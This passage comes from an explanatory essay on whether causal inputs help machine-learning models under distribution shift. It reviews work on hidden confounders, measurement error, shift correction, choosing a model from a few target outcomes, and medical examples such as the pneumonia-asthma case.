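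The paper's more useful point is that a model built on causes can predict worse than one built on a symptom if the causes are measured badly. Suppose a skin cancer dataset records the total of the two causes with an error of variance 2. The best prediction from the recorded total then has an error of 2, while a prediction from the well-measured symptom X₄ alone has an error of 0.75. Bad measurement also breaks the invariance. If the true total rises by 1 on average, predictions from the recorded total become 0.5 too low on average, even though the total still affects the disease in the same way. Survey answers about income, diet or exercise are probably not accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

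### Shifts in hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues attribute the same results to hidden confounders whose distributions differ between environments. State policies, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When such a confounder shifts, P(Y | recorded causes) can change, and inputs that aren't causes can then help prediction by acting as proxies for the confounder.

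Their theory measures how much a prediction Ŷ reveals about the outcome with mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. If a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the outcome, and either the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs, they claim that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

where E is the environment. The first term on the right is the information that the model's features carry about the outcome within each environment. The second is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn relations specific to each environment instead of a single invariant one.

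Their general formula has a term for each of four kinds of shift, and the simpler version requires these terms to cancel, which they don't always do. In the earlier example, an unrecorded infection causes both fever and a rash, and the data contain equal numbers of patients from before and after the infection became rarer. Fever carries 0.26 bits of information about the rash in the combined data, but only 0.21 bits on average within each period. Fever doesn't cause the rash in that example, but a slight direct effect would barely change these numbers. Reddy and colleagues report that the terms nearly cancel in many of their experiments, so the simpler version may still be a fair approximation for those data.

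A second result concerns inputs that are informative about the outcome but are neither its causes nor its effects. Under the paper's assumptions, adding these inputs gives the model more information about the outcome within each environment and makes P(Y | inputs) change less between environments, but it also makes the inputs themselves differ more. This would explain why a method that forces the inputs to look alike across environments can discard information the model needs.

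The evidence for confounding as the cause is less convincing than the general idea. Reddy and colleagues found that P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all differed between environments in all eight datasets, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. Selection, or changes in several mechanisms at once, would produce the same pattern. Their estimates are also doubtful, because in seven datasets they put the change in P(Y|X) at 1.88 to 2.13 on the mutual-information scale, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit.

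Nastl and Hardt's results with invariant causal prediction offer some independent support. They could run the method on six tasks, and in four of them it rejected every set of inputs. With plenty of data, this should happen if the outcome's own mechanism or a hidden confounder shifts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test may also reject a set for a trivial departure from its assumptions when a dataset has over 100,000 cases, as their income dataset does.

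### Keeping an unstable input and correcting it

If unstable inputs are informative, the team may be able to use them while adjusting for the shift. Reddy and colleagues describe a method by Eastwood and colleagues that does this without outcomes from the target. It uses predictions from the stable inputs to learn how the unstable ones now relate to the outcome, and it assumes that the stable and unstable inputs are independent among cases with the same outcome. On a medical dataset that wasn't designed for the method, ordinary training on pooled data remained competitive.

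The skin cancer example shows what such a correction could gain. In the target, the average of X₃ exceeds the average severity by t, and the average severity equals the average of X₁ + X₂. The team can therefore estimate t from the inputs alone:

t = average of X₃ − average of (X₁ + X₂)

If the team subtracts t from every value of X₃ and applies the original model, the error is 0.33 whatever the size of the shift. Discarding X₃ would leave an error of 0.50, and discarding both symptoms would leave 1.00. The correction lets the model keep every input, but it works only because the team knows the causal graph and knows that the shift adds a constant to X₃.

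### Choosing a model with a few outcomes from the target

A team that doesn't know which mechanisms have changed could train several models on source data, each with a different set of inputs, and use a few target cases with known outcomes to choose among them. Kostin and colleagues study how many target cases this takes for linear regression. They define the margin, Δ, as the difference in target error between the best model and another one.

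The obvious approach is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases. With M candidates and n cases, the standard guarantee for this approach allows an extra error of about √(log M / n). Kostin and colleagues reduce it with a more careful procedure:

1. Split the target cases into two halves, and train a new model on the first half.
2. Discard any candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of the new model. If none remains, use the new model.
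3. On the second half, combine the remaining candidates into a single prediction, and discard those that differ from it by more than about log M / n.
4. Repeat the third step until it discards no more candidates, or would discard all of them.

The result is never much worse than training on the target cases alone, and it can match the best candidate if every margin is at least about log M / n. With M = 8 candidates and n = 100 cases, log M / n is 0.02 and √(log M / n) is 0.14, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't specify. The careful procedure can therefore exploit much smaller differences between candidates.

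The guarantee requires plentiful source data, a limited shift in the inputs, and a minimum number of target cases that grows with the number of inputs. When the best candidate is very good, its error can be much lower than that of a model trained on so few target cases.

The paper also proves that, with two candidates, no method can reliably avoid an extra error proportional to Δ if n is below some constant divided by Δ, even with unlimited source data. It leaves open whether the factor log M is necessary when there are more candidates.

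Suppose the team in the skin cancer example must choose between a model that uses all four inputs and one that uses the causes plus X₄. The margin between them is 0.06 for a shift of 1 and 0.28 for a shift of 2, so the team needs about five times as many target cases to choose correctly at the smaller shift. A wrong choice also does less harm when the margin is small. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large, as the worst-case theorem would suggest.

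Causal knowledge helps this procedure by shortening the list of candidates. With 20 inputs, the logarithm of the number of possible subsets is 20 times the logarithm of 2, so under the guarantee, a team that can reduce the list to two candidates could use a margin 20 times smaller. But the guarantee applies to any list, however it was chosen. A list based on a wrong graph may contain no good candidate, and the team then has to rely on what it can learn from the target cases alone.

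### What adapting to many shifts requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider the converse question of whether holding up under shift requires a causal model. They study a decision-maker whose choices don't affect the variables it is uncertain about. They prove that if its decisions are close to the best possible under a large enough range of shifts caused by interventions on its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The proof works by gradually varying an intervention to find the point where the best decision changes. That point reveals a probability, and enough such points reveal the graph and its mechanisms.

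This is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results. They tested models that stayed fixed after training, usually on one shift per task, and a model can do well on such a test by using correlations that happen to survive that shift. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model should use only causes as inputs. A causal model of the skin cancer data includes the symptoms and the mechanisms that produce them, so it can be used to correct X₃ when X₃ shifts.

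### Better predictions and better explanations

The claim that causal methods handle distribution shift better can mean that a model with causal inputs predicts better in a new environment, or that a causal analysis better explains why a model failed, whatever inputs the model uses. Nastl and Hardt's experiments, and the replies to them, test only the claim about prediction. For ordinary tabular data, they are good evidence against it.

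These experiments don't test the claim about explanation, because none of them required anyone to explain why accuracy had dropped. Testing it would take failures with known causes and a comparison between causal and other diagnoses, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests on artificial faces. Attribution methods work on any fixed model, so a team can train on every input and still use a causal graph to find out what went wrong.

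Some of the reasons causal inputs did badly still matter for diagnosis. Hidden confounders, missing causes and inaccurate measurements invalidate an attribution just as they invalidate the worst-case theorem. If no set of recorded inputs has a stable relation to the outcome in four of six tasks, an analyst with similar data should be slow to assume that the graph is complete.

Nastl and Hardt themselves point to two medical cases where causal reasoning may help. In one, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance dropped sharply when the hospital changed its information system in 2008, but much less when the researchers had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Grouping addresses how the hospital records data and doesn't require removing non-causal inputs.

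The other case is a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The data came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states. Patients with asthma had a lower death rate than others because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. A model that learned this correlation could have been accurate in all of those hospitals, and would have scored higher than one without it on a test like Nastl and Hardt's. But if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have missed the intensive care that kept their death rate low. A causal graph with arrows from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to survival shows this danger before anyone uses the model.
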